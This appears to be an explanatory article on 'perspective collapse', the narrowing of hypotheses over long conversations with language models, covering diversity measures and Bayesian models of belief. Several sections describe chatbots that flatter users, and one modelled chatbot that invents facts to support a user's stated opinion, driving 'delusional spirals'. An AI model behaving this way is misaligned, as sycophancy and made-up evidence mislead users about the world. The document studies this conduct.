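# Perspective collapse in long conversations with language models

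## What narrowing in a conversation means

Perspective collapse occurs when a person and a language model consider fewer explanations, answers or ways of looking at a problem as their conversation goes on, although nothing they have learned along the way justifies the narrowing. People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to think through business decisions, illnesses and research ideas, sometimes over dozens of messages. Researchers have looked for narrowing with mathematical models of belief, scripted tests, experiments on people and records of real use, and their results do not all concern the same thing.

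Suppose the owner of a shoe shop tells a model that her sales have fallen by a fifth since spring. She can think of five reasons: a price rise in March, a new competitor, roadworks outside the door, a wet summer and a weaker range of stock. The model discusses all five and remarks that price rises often put regular customers off. She replies that she had been uneasy about the prices herself. The model agrees that this deserves attention and asks which items went up most. They move on to discounts, then to how to announce one, and the twelfth message is a finished plan for an autumn sale. By then price is the only explanation they are considering, though neither has looked at the sales of items whose price stayed the same or asked when the roadworks began.

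Each message, hers or the model's, is a turn, so this conversation has twelve turns. The context is all the text a model reads before it writes its next message, including its own earlier messages. At turn 12, it consists of eleven messages, most of them about prices. A hypothesis is an answer or explanation that could be true or false, such as "the roadworks kept customers away". A framing is a way of posing a question, and it determines which considerations and answers look relevant. The roadworks are a possible answer to "Why did sales fall?" but not to "How should the shop lower its prices?" The conversation changed from the first question to the second around turn 6, and neither she nor the model mentioned the change.

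Breadth is how many distinct hypotheses or framings are under consideration at a given point, and how evenly they are weighted. One measure is the effective number of hypotheses, which is the exponential of the entropy of their probabilities. Five equally likely explanations give 5. If one of them, such as price, has half the probability and the other four share the rest equally, the number is 4. If price has 96% and the others have 1% each, it is about 1.25, although all five remain possible.

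### What it is easily confused with

Suppose the owner had checked her till records and found that sales dropped in the week of the price rise, and only for the items whose prices went up. The count would still fall from five explanations to one, but giving up the other four would be sound reasoning. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) attribute the difference to where the data come from. A reasoner who updates correctly on data from the real process moves towards the truth, but if someone picks examples because they fit her current guess, she grows more certain of it without getting any closer to the truth. *Martingale Score* (2025) offers a more mechanical check, measuring how well a model's starting belief alone predicts the later change in that belief. Someone who responds only to evidence cannot predict which way her opinion will move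 next, so if beliefs keep moving further in the direction they already leaned, something besides evidence is influencing them.

Hypotheses also disappear when the topic changes. If the owner asks at turn 7 for help with a delivery contract, all five explanations drop out of the text, but this is not perspective collapse. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had language models talk to each other and used two measurements to distinguish a change of topic from narrowing. They measured how far the text had moved from where it began and how widely the meanings within one stretch of it spread. For the spread, they used the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set of texts contains. When the movement levelled off and the spread still shrank, they interpreted this as narrowing.

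Models can also gradually depart from the role that a developer or user gave them, which researchers call persona drift (*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, 2026). The drift depends heavily on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of three open models that tracks how far a model is acting as its usual assistant self. The models stayed in character during coding and how-to questions, but emotional disclosures and questions about their own workings pulled them out of it. A chat about shoe prices is a how-to conversation, so any narrowing in it would probably happen with the model fully in character.

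Narrowing is also different from a loss of accuracy. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested fifteen models on the same tasks, given either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was on average 39% lower with the pieces. The models' best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs widened a great deal. Scores can fall for reasons unrelated to breadth, such as arithmetic errors. A collapsed conversation can also reach the right answer by luck, as the shop owner's did if prices really are to blame.

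Even a clear case of collapse may show in only one of three places: the model's text, the user's beliefs, or what the two discuss. The owner may still suspect the roadworks without mentioning them, so a study of beliefs has to ask people directly. Batista and Griffiths did this by having participants rate how likely their own hypothesis was.

What the pair discusses should be measured separately, because it determines which evidence turns up. In *CLIMB* (2026), a test in which models play doctors questioning a patient with several illnesses at once, a model called afresh after each turn read the transcript without seeing the doctor's hypotheses and judged what the evidence supported. Even without seeing them, this model came to favour the doctor's opening diagnosis. That diagnosis's lead over an equally severe illness, which the patient also had, grew from 8 points to 16 (the second figure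 is rough, with an interval from 2 to 29). The doctor's questions had focused on the opening diagnosis, so the evidence did too. A narrow conversation can thus produce evidence that seems to justify its narrowness, and a strict reading of the definition would exclude it. A fairer comparison includes evidence that the pair could easily have asked for, such as the date the roadworks began.

Several known tendencies could have caused the slide in the shop conversation. Anchoring is the influence of an early value, answer or guess on later judgments, and the model's remark at turn 2 about price rises may have had this effect. Premature commitment means settling on an answer before having the information needed to choose it. The models that Laban and Hayashi tested did this when they proposed full solutions before the user had finished describing the task. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree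 with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The owner confessed that she was uneasy about the prices, and the model agreed with her in its next message. This one transcript isn't enough to tell which of these tendencies caused the slide.

### Three claims

People who say that long conversations with chatbots narrow thinking may mean that the model's first answers already cover a narrow range, and that later turns add little to the narrowness. Researchers test this claim by asking a model the same question in many fresh conversations and comparing the range of first answers with a list of valid answers or with a group of people's answers. If the model's answers range as widely as people's do, the claim is wrong.

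A different claim is that early turns determine later ones. We can test this by changing an early turn while keeping every fact the same, for example by having the model comment on the roadworks at turn 2 instead of the prices. The early turn decided the outcome if turn 12 now contains a plan for signs that guide customers around the digging, but not if both versions reach the same result. This claim could be true even if breadth dropped only once, at turn 2, and stayed level for the next hundred turns.

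The claim that breadth keeps shrinking as turns accumulate requires the most evidence, because it describes the whole conversation. A steady fall from five explanations to one would support it, provided that a reader given the same evidence in a single message still takes several explanations seriously. A fall to two by turn 4 with still two at turn 40 would count against it, as would a breadth that recovers later in the conversation.

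The field's terms do not match these claims one to one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, use "contextual inertia" for a model's holding to its earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, describe models that imitate their own earlier replies as if these were examples to follow. In both cases, early turns fix later ones. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, use "epistemic narrowness" for repeatedly returning to a few of many valid answers, which a model can do in its very first message. Kong and colleagues use "semantic collapse" for both exploration that becomes more constrained within a conversation and persistently small differences between separate conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn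 LLM Conversations* (2026) uses the term "attractor states" and relates the phenomenon to persona drift.

### How narrow the first answer already is

Kirsten and colleagues define breadth as coverage, the share of all valid answers to a question that a model's answers include. How much coverage is enough depends on the task. When they asked models to write about well-known members of various professions, ten attempts yielded on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names, depending on the model. A hundred attempts at "a famous physicist" covered about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, and Einstein appeared most often. Ten requests for a proof that there are infinitely many primes produced Euclid's proof each time, although at least 200 proofs are known. But extra turns can increase coverage if the user asks for alternatives. For every model tested, ten replies in a conversation with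 such follow-up requests contained more valid names than ten fresh conversations did.

Most questions have no list of valid answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They put 100 of these queries to each model fifty times and report detailed results for 25 models. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and computed how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the fifty replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82.

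A similarity of 0.8 should be compared with the similarity of replies that express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this for pairs of replies to the same prompt, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect remains but is smaller. It also appears in newer models. A pool of fifteen that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.805, and four fifths of its metaphors for time used the river. However, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

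*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared models with people and found that 245 of 253 pairs of models gave more similar answers than pairs of people did. The eight exceptions all involved very small models whose non-English text broke down. The human baseline is thin, since only about three people answered each prompt. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that teaching material from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.5-Flash was still 27.3% more homogeneous in meaning than human-written material when the prompt asked for diversity. Conversations therefore do seem to start narrow, though the effect looks smaller than the similarity scores of 2025 suggested.

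Much of the narrowness arises during training. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and turn it into an assistant in several stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through these stages, testing 13 saved versions on 15 tasks with 16 answers to each prompt. The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished ones, meaning that 16 answers had only as much variety as fewer than two completely different ones. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also reports a decline in diversity for continuations of Reddit discussions. In Olmo 3, the timing of the loss varied with the training data. The version that learned to reason from the worked answers of two other models lost 62% of the base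 model's semantic diversity in the first stage. A version trained on more varied sources lost 38% in that stage and another 23% when it trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Some of this loss is welcome, because removing wrong answers also reduces variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one programming test, against 83% on a test of following precise instructions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites Shypula and colleagues (2025) for the similar caution that less variety overall need not mean less variety among the good answers. The loss is harder to justify for stories, since there are no wrong ones to remove. The Vendi Score for stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a language model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than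 97% of the time.

All these scores compare separate answers, but a user in one conversation sees only one of them. As *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out, a single response can set out the whole range of reasonable answers. If a model gave every shop owner the same list of five causes, the similarity measure would rate it as very narrow, even though each owner would see a quite broad answer. In the pool of Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of 750 replies offered several time metaphors. The effective number of metaphors is 6.23 when every metaphor in every reply is counted, but 1.86 among the replies that committed to a single metaphor. A shared list may still do harm across a population. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) worry about millions of people receiving the same suggestions.

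A conversation that opens with fewer than two effective hypotheses has hardly any breadth to lose, so it will look stable however long it runs. Researchers can test for further narrowing only in conversations that start with several hypotheses, as the shop owner's did with her five reasons.

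## How the breadth of a conversation is measured

To find out whether a conversation narrows, researchers need to measure its breadth early and late, for example at turn 4 and turn 40. Most measures come from work on large collections of texts. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides the diversity of such a collection into three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. The shop owner's five explanations have a variety of five. If nine messages out of ten are about prices, the balance is poor. The disparity would be lower if all five explanations were different kinds of price rise. Breadth combines variety and balance, but many measures also respond to disparity.

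### Counting words

The simplest measure is the number of different words. Kong and colleagues count those used since the conversation began, |U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₜ|, where Uₜ is the set of words in stretch t. This total can never fall, so only slower growth could indicate narrowing. But growth slows in any text because the common words come up early, so the total needs a baseline. If a word makes up a share p of the text, the chance that it appears at least once in n randomly drawn words is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for all the words gives the number of different words expected by chance.

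The ratio of distinct words to total words has the opposite problem, because it tends to drop as a text gets longer. For dialogues of different lengths, *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) uses a length-adjusted version instead. Karouzos and colleagues divide the number of distinct words and short phrases, U, by V(1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ), the number of distinct items expected in T random draws from a vocabulary of size V.

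*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) measures several aspects of vocabulary separately, including how many different words a text has, how evenly it uses them, and how far apart the repetitions are. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) finds no standard method and recommends reporting three scores that correlate only weakly with one another: how well the texts compress, how often long phrases recur, and how much the texts overlap.

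All of these measures miss paraphrase. "The roadworks kept people away" and "customers avoided the street while it was dug up" express the same hypothesis with hardly any words in common. In the stories that Karouzos and colleagues collected, the length-corrected word score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one finished model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Kong and colleagues also found that when models talked to each other, their vocabulary grew but the range of meaning stayed narrow.

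### Distances between meanings

Embeddings are meant to solve the paraphrase problem. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and the cosine distance is 1 minus this number. Kong and colleagues cut each conversation into stretches of ten rounds, compute an embedding e for each stretch, and calculate three distances:

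- from the opening: 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)
- from the stretch before: 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)
- between separate runs: the average of 1 − cos(eᵢₜ, eⱼₜ) over all pairs of conversations i and j at the same stage t

Each stretch becomes a single point, roughly the average of what it contains, so these distances measure how much a conversation's content has shifted, not how broad it is. Suppose the five explanations for the shop's sales were five directions at right angles. A stretch that gives all five equal attention then has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with a stretch that is only about prices. The distance between them is 0.55, whether the conversation narrows from all five explanations to prices or widens from prices to all five. A conversation that covers all five equally in every stretch stays at a distance of 0 and keeps its full breadth. One that spends a stretch on prices, the next on the roadworks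 and the next on the weather moves by 1 each time, though it never discusses more than one explanation at once.

Distance from the opening cannot prove narrowing by itself, whether it rises, falls or levels off. It also depends heavily on where the opening ends. Kong and colleagues trained a small model to move away from what it and its partners had already written. The training added 0.403 to the distance measured from the first ten rounds, but only 0.094 to the distance measured from the next ten, which was no longer statistically significant. Most of the movement had therefore happened at the very beginning. The distance between separate runs also increased, but the transcripts showed that each run had decayed into a different kind of gibberish.

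A measure of spread has to compare the messages within one stretch. The most common choice is the average distance between all pairs of messages, which becomes less sensitive as the number of ideas grows. For example, suppose a stretch is divided equally among unrelated ideas, and all the messages about each idea are identical. If the average includes each message paired with itself, two ideas score 0.5, four score 0.75 and eight score 0.875.

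### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated ideas doubles. It starts from a table K of the similarities between every pair of n messages. Dividing the table by n and finding its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, which describe how the variation splits into independent directions. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they have an entropy just as probabilities do, and the score is the exponential of that entropy:

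exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The calculation is easy to do by hand for four messages if the similarity between two messages is 1 when they express the same idea and 0 otherwise. Each non-zero eigenvalue is then the share of messages that express one idea.

| Four messages | Eigenvalues | Calculation | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | exp(ln 4) | 4 |
| Two identical pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | exp(ln 2) | 2 |
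| Three alike, one different | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | exp(0.216 + 0.347) | about 1.75 |

The last two sets both contain two ideas, but the last one scores lower because its ideas are less balanced. How much a rare idea should count is a matter of choice. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of such effective numbers from ecology. For three messages alike and one different, the version that ignores balance gives 2, while one that puts more weight on common ideas gives 1/(¾² + ¼²), or 1.6. Someone looking for lost alternatives may well prefer a version that gives rare ideas more weight, since a single remark about the roadworks can keep that explanation under consideration.

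Real embeddings hardly ever have a similarity of 0. If four messages express four different ideas but each pair has a similarity of 0.7, one eigenvalue is 0.775, the other three are 0.075 each, and the score is about 2.2 instead of 4. Schaeffer and colleagues found about this level of similarity for such replies. A Vendi Score computed from embeddings therefore doesn't count ideas, but it is useful for comparisons if the embedding model and the number of messages stay the same. Kong and colleagues divide the score by the number of messages, so its maximum is 1 for any sample size, but samples of different sizes still aren't fully comparable.

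Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures, including this one, on sets of 10,000 items in which only variety, balance or disparity changed. They checked whether each measure put five such sets in the right order. Six measures did well on artificial data, but none reached the same standard on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the Vendi Score's average correlation with the true order was 0.77. The best measure, graph entropy, which builds a network from the texts, reached 0.88. The average distance between pairs did so much worse that Su and colleagues advise against using it.

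No measure responded to one component alone. A falling Vendi Score could mean that the roadworks had dropped out, that prices had taken over most of the messages, or that the explanations had become more alike. Only the first two are a loss of breadth. The test also used thousands of single sentences, whereas a conversation may have forty messages of several paragraphs each, so the ranking of the measures may not hold for conversations. Agreement between the Vendi Score and the average pairwise distance adds little because, as Karouzos and colleagues point out, the two come from the same table of similarities and are not independent evidence.

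Texts that contradict each other, such as "prices are to blame" and "prices are not to blame", may still have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also use a classifier to estimate, for each pair of texts, the probability that one implies the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. They subtract the second probability from the first, average the results across pairs, and subtract that average from 1. A score of 0 means the texts imply each other, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and anything higher means that contradictions outweigh agreement. On contested questions, one finished model scored above 1 even though its answers had similar embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the answers expressed different positions or were just inconsistent.

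### Labelling what each message does

Researchers can also sort sentences by their function in the conversation. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) sort them into ten kinds of move, such as validating feelings, asking a question and giving advice, in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*. If Q(k) is the share of move k in a reply, the entropy −Σ Q(k) ln Q(k) measures how varied its moves are. They compare the reply with the previous one, whose shares are P(k), using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ Q(k) ln(Q(k)/P(k)), which is 0 if the mix of moves is the same. A move that appears only in the new reply would make the divergence infinite, so they add 0.1 to every count and cap the result at 5.

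KL divergence, like the distance between adjacent stretches, measures change from one turn to the next. Suppose a reply has two sentences of validation and two of advice, and the next has four questions. The divergence is about 2.9, and if the model then returns to validation and advice, it is about 2.5. The model could alternate like this for a hundred turns, and the divergence would stay high even though the model used only three moves. Measuring breadth over a longer stretch requires the entropy of all its moves together.

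Zhan and colleagues also calculate "stickiness", the probability that a move in one reply reappears in the next. By this measure, models reuse moves more than people do when giving emotional support, a difference that a comparison of embeddings had not detected. Stickiness needs a baseline, because a move that occurs in 80% of replies will usually reappear even if each reply is independent of the last. So they also report how often a move occurs when the previous reply lacked it. A classifier labels the moves, with an average F1 score of 0.80 (1 would mean no missed or false labels), but it was tested only on replies written by people.

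Classifying a turn by its move doesn't record its subject matter. Three successive questions from a model about the weather, the roadworks and the new competitor are all the same move, but they cover three different hypotheses.

### Counting named alternatives

The most direct approach is to list the possible answers or explanations and count how many come up. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) used it in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* because they distrusted embeddings as a measure of similarity. They compared ideas for fitness products from people and from GPT-4o. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37 because they were worded differently. GPT-4o's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

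They gave each idea one of nine industry contexts, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms. They then counted how many of the 28 categories a set of ideas covered, how many of the 810 possible combinations it contained, and on how many of the three dimensions two ideas differed on average. An embedding measure put the groups in the same order but gave a gap between people and the model two to three times as large as these counts did. Using categories also involves choices. The kettlebell and the jump rope would probably share a need and a product form, so they would be close by this measure too.

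Deng and colleagues measure the start of a session and what happens afterwards separately, since a single score would mix the two. The range of first ideas across separate sessions shows how narrow the start is. To measure what follows, they count the categories that each session has covered after one idea, two ideas and so on up to ten, and fit a line through the counts. A flatter line means that the session keeps returning to the same categories. Some flattening is unavoidable because there are only 28 categories, and ten ideas with three new categories each would need 30. The counts are also cumulative, like the vocabulary count, so the slope can show that new categories have stopped appearing but not that old ones have been abandoned.

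For explanations of an event, the effective number of hypotheses is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which is the Vendi Score formula with probabilities in place of eigenvalues. Kong and colleagues apply this formula to topics that a statistical model infers from word counts. This avoids embeddings, but a topic such as "prices" may contain several hypotheses or none.

A list of named alternatives also shows which ones have dropped out of the conversation. Karouzos and colleagues concede that their measures of spread cannot do this, so a model might keep a high score while losing an entire viewpoint. But someone has to write the list beforehand, and it will omit any explanation that nobody thought of. Framings are even harder to list. When the shop owner and the model moved on to how to lower prices, both might still have given the roadworks a 10% chance if asked, so the probabilities would not show that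 the question had changed.

### What else can change the numbers

Longer messages tend to have embeddings closer together because each covers more. Kong and colleagues found that messages in Reddit threads were on average 0.327 further from the opening message than those in conversations between models. Adjusting for message length reduced the gap to between 0.21 and 0.25, so length accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the original gap. Comparing blocks of equal length avoids this problem, but the blocks can be too short to hold a complete explanation. One of their analyses used blocks of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about a dozen words.

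The topic also affects breadth, since some questions invite more varied answers than others. Kong and colleagues therefore also compared discussions by people and models that started from the same six Reddit questions, using 20,000 tokens of each discussion. The number of speakers still differed, because many people write in a Reddit thread and each model conversation had only three participants. Adjusting for this reduced the gap between people and models in the normalised Vendi Score from 0.313 to 0.225.

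The choice of embedding model can change a result too. Su and colleagues tried three models built to capture meaning, and the average pairwise distance ranged from weak to strong at detecting balance, depending on the model. An embedding model built to capture writing style could not detect differences in meaning at all.

Researchers often use a language model to check embedding distances. Kong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rate how similar in meaning 200 pairs of excerpts were, without seeing the distances. The ratings correlated strongly with the distances (−0.86 and −0.72). This supports the embeddings as a rough guide to meaning, but no people rated the pairs, and the two models may make the same errors. The pairs also came from a pool of fifteen conversations, so by chance only about 13 of the 200 would match two excerpts from the same conversation. The check therefore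 provides little evidence that the distances can detect small changes between the early and late parts of one conversation, as a study of narrowing requires.

Records of real use are also subject to survivorship bias, because conversations that reach turn 30 differ from those that end at turn 3. Of the 2,000 Reddit threads that Kong and colleagues collected, 1,008 remained at message 92. Suppose that 80 of 100 conversations have four hypotheses in play throughout and stop at turn 3, while the other 20 have two throughout and continue to turn 30. Average breadth falls from 3.6 to 2, although no conversation has narrowed. The average can also be biased upward if people give up on narrow conversations early. Following the same conversations from start to finish removes the false trend in this example, but the conversations that last may still develop in unusual ways.

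### Asking inside the conversation or outside it

Asking which hypotheses are still being considered widens the conversation a researcher is trying to measure. If the researcher asks the model at turn 12, "What else might explain the fall in sales?", it will probably mention the roadworks. Its answer then becomes part of the context, so turn 13 begins with a fresh list of alternatives. Asking the shop owner has the same effect.

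A researcher can ask the question in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, which leaves the original unchanged. The answer still shows what the model can produce on request, which may be much more than it volunteers. Kirsten and colleagues separately measure the range that people get by default and the range that a model gives when someone asks for alternatives. If the model mentions the roadworks again as soon as someone asks, that explanation had dropped out of the discussion, but the model could still produce it.

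*CLIMB* gives a fresh model the transcript with the participants' guesses removed, to show which explanations the evidence so far supports. If the model still rates three explanations as plausible while the participants discuss only one, the evidence does not account for the difference.

### What a good test needs

Conversations of different lengths have to present the same problem and the same facts, and several explanations have to remain reasonable at the end. In the shop example, every conversation would include the same sales figures and the same dates for the roadworks. Otherwise a longer conversation would also contain more evidence, which would justify some loss of breadth.

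Researchers should assign the length of each conversation at random, for example 4, 12 or 40 turns, instead of letting people stop when they like. This avoids survivorship bias as long as few people quit early. Measuring breadth at several points also shows whether it fell once early on or declined steadily.

Each conversation needs a fresh-start control, in which a new copy of the model receives the same facts in one message. If the new copy's answers are just as narrow, the conversation did not cause the narrowness. A second control could add unrelated text as long as the conversation, to test whether a long context reduces breadth regardless of its content.

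People should do the same task as the model under the same conditions, because people's thinking narrows too. Deng and colleagues come close to this. Their 99 participants and 99 model sessions each produced ten ideas, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view, and the researchers excluded participants who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens. But brainstorming involves no evidence, so it cannot show whether the people or the models discarded an explanation too soon.

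The main measure of breadth should be which explanations the participants raise unprompted, how much attention each one gets, and how probable the participants consider each one when asked outside the conversation. People should check a sample of the labels assigned to passages, without knowing which turn each passage came from. Embedding scores can then help find ideas missing from the list of explanations.

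## Models of belief that predict narrowing

A mathematical model of a conversation avoids most of these measurement problems. The modeller decides what the user believes at the start, how the chatbot picks its replies and how the user responds to them. The modeller can then calculate the breadth of her beliefs after any number of turns. In the simplest models, the user is a perfect reasoner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If her beliefs still narrow without good reason, the cause must be how the chatbot picked its replies, together with what she assumed about how it picked them.

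### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths describe a user who is trying to discover a rule. She gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h) and tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h\*. The chatbot replies with an example, d, drawn from p(d|h\*), the distribution of examples that would occur if h\* were true. She treats d as independent evidence about the world, so she multiplies each p(h) by p(d|h), the chance of seeing d if h were true, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

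Suppose she has seen the numbers 2-4-6 and is considering three rules: the numbers rise in steps of 2, in steps of 2 or 4, or in steps of 2, 4 or 6. Under each rule, the permitted steps are equally common. She gives the rules probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and suggests the first one. The chatbot replies with 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, then 31-33-35. A step of 2 has a probability of 1 under the first rule, 1/2 under the second and 1/3 under the third.

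| Examples received | Steps of 2 | Steps of 2 or 4 | Steps of 2, 4 or 6 | Effective number of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| One | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Two | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Three | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

The last row comes from 0.5 × 1, 0.3 × 1/8 and 0.2 × 1/27, each divided by their total. Her arithmetic is correct, and all three rules allow every example she received. But the chatbot would have sent steps of 2 whatever the rule was, so the examples contain no information about which rule is true.

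More rounds make her still more certain. After n examples, the logarithm of each hypothesis's probability is log p(h) + Σ log p(dᵢ|h), plus a constant shared by all hypotheses. As n grows, the sum approaches n times the average of log p(d|h), which is highest for h\*, the hypothesis that generated the examples. Each example doubles the odds of h\* against the second rule and triples them against the third, so after ten examples she is more than 99.9% sure of h\*.

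The average belief of many such users doesn't change, however. Batista and Griffiths assume that each user picks the hypothesis she states at random, with probability equal to her belief in it. The chance that the chatbot sends example d is then Σ p(d|h\*)p(h\*), summed over all the hypotheses she might state. This is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when we average her new belief over all possible examples:

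Σ_d [p(d|h)p(h) / Σ p(d|h′)p(h′)] × [Σ p(d|h\*)p(h\*)] = Σ_d p(d|h)p(h) = p(h)

Among 1,000 users with the starting beliefs in the table, about 500 state the first rule, 300 the second and 200 the third. After one reply, about 717 users have seen a step of 2 and believe the first rule with probability 0.70. The other 283 have seen a step of 4 or 6 and know the first rule is false. The average belief in the first rule is still 0.717 × 0.70, or about 0.5, but the average effective number of hypotheses has dropped from 2.8 to about 2.1. After many rounds, about 500 users are almost certain of the first rule, 300 of the second and 200 of the third, so if the third rule is true, about 800 users are almost certain of a false rule.

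A chatbot that ignored the user's guess and sampled from the truth would send steps of 2, 4 and 6 equally often in this case. A single step of 6 rules out both false hypotheses. About 70% of users would see one within three rounds and 98% within ten, while only 4% would get three steps of 2 in a row and end up in the last row of the table. Breadth would also soon fall to 1 for most users of this chatbot, but the evidence would justify the narrowing.

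The average belief stays constant only if users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. People may well state their favourite every time, in which case all 1,000 users would suggest the first rule, and the average belief in it would be 0.92 after three rounds. If users do state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, as in Batista and Griffiths's model, the starting belief doesn't predict the average change. The *Martingale Score*, described earlier, checks whether a starting belief predicts its own later change, so it would miss the narrowing. When Batista and Griffiths tested their account on people, confidence rose even with an unmodified chatbot.

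### A chatbot that flatters some of the time

No real chatbot agrees with everything. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled one that flatters with probability π and is otherwise impartial. The user is deciding between a truth and a falsehood, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. A round has four steps:

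1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. If it flatters, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it correctly.
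4. The user updates her belief as if every reply were impartial.

Each reply therefore multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has had 12 more replies for it than against it, since she needs odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π.

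The user's opinion affects the next reply, which affects her opinion in turn. At π = 0.8, an undecided user gets a reply supporting the falsehood 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4). Once she is 90% sure of the falsehood, she gets such a reply 80% of the time. Some simulated users therefore quickly become sure of the truth, and others of the falsehood.

With an impartial chatbot, spirals were very rare, and with one that always flattered, half the users had one. The rate was already significantly above the impartial level at π = 0.1. To separate flattery from mere invention, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up replies at random with probability π, whatever the user had said. It caused significantly fewer spirals at every value of π above zero. The rules are simple enough to calculate approximate rates for 100 rounds:

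| π | Flattering chatbot | Chatbot that invents at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% |

At π = 0.5, the first few replies largely determine the outcome. The user's chance of a spiral starts at 31%, rises to about 78% if replies supporting the falsehood outnumber those supporting the truth by three, and drops to about 4% if the reverse happens. In this model, early turns influence later ones and breadth keeps shrinking, so two of the three claims about narrowing are true at the same time.

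This flatterer is more extreme than the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths. A user who is 70% sure of an opinion and believes the chatbot is impartial should expect 54% of its replies to support that opinion. If the chatbot always flatters, 70% of its replies support it, so her belief tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which the *Martingale Score* could detect.

Preventing the chatbot from making things up helps only partly. In another version of the model, a flattering reply has to be one of the two true facts. When the user states the falsehood, at least one of the facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the chatbot can choose that one. A chatbot that always flatters then leads about 15% of users into a spiral, compared with 50% when it can invent facts. Chandra and colleagues found that even the chatbot limited to true facts raised the rate of spirals significantly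 at π = 0.1.

### A user who expects flattery

The simulated users described so far ignore how the chatbot selects its replies. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about the chatbot and the world together. Spirals were much rarer among informed users. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the vertical axis for informed users stops at 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users.

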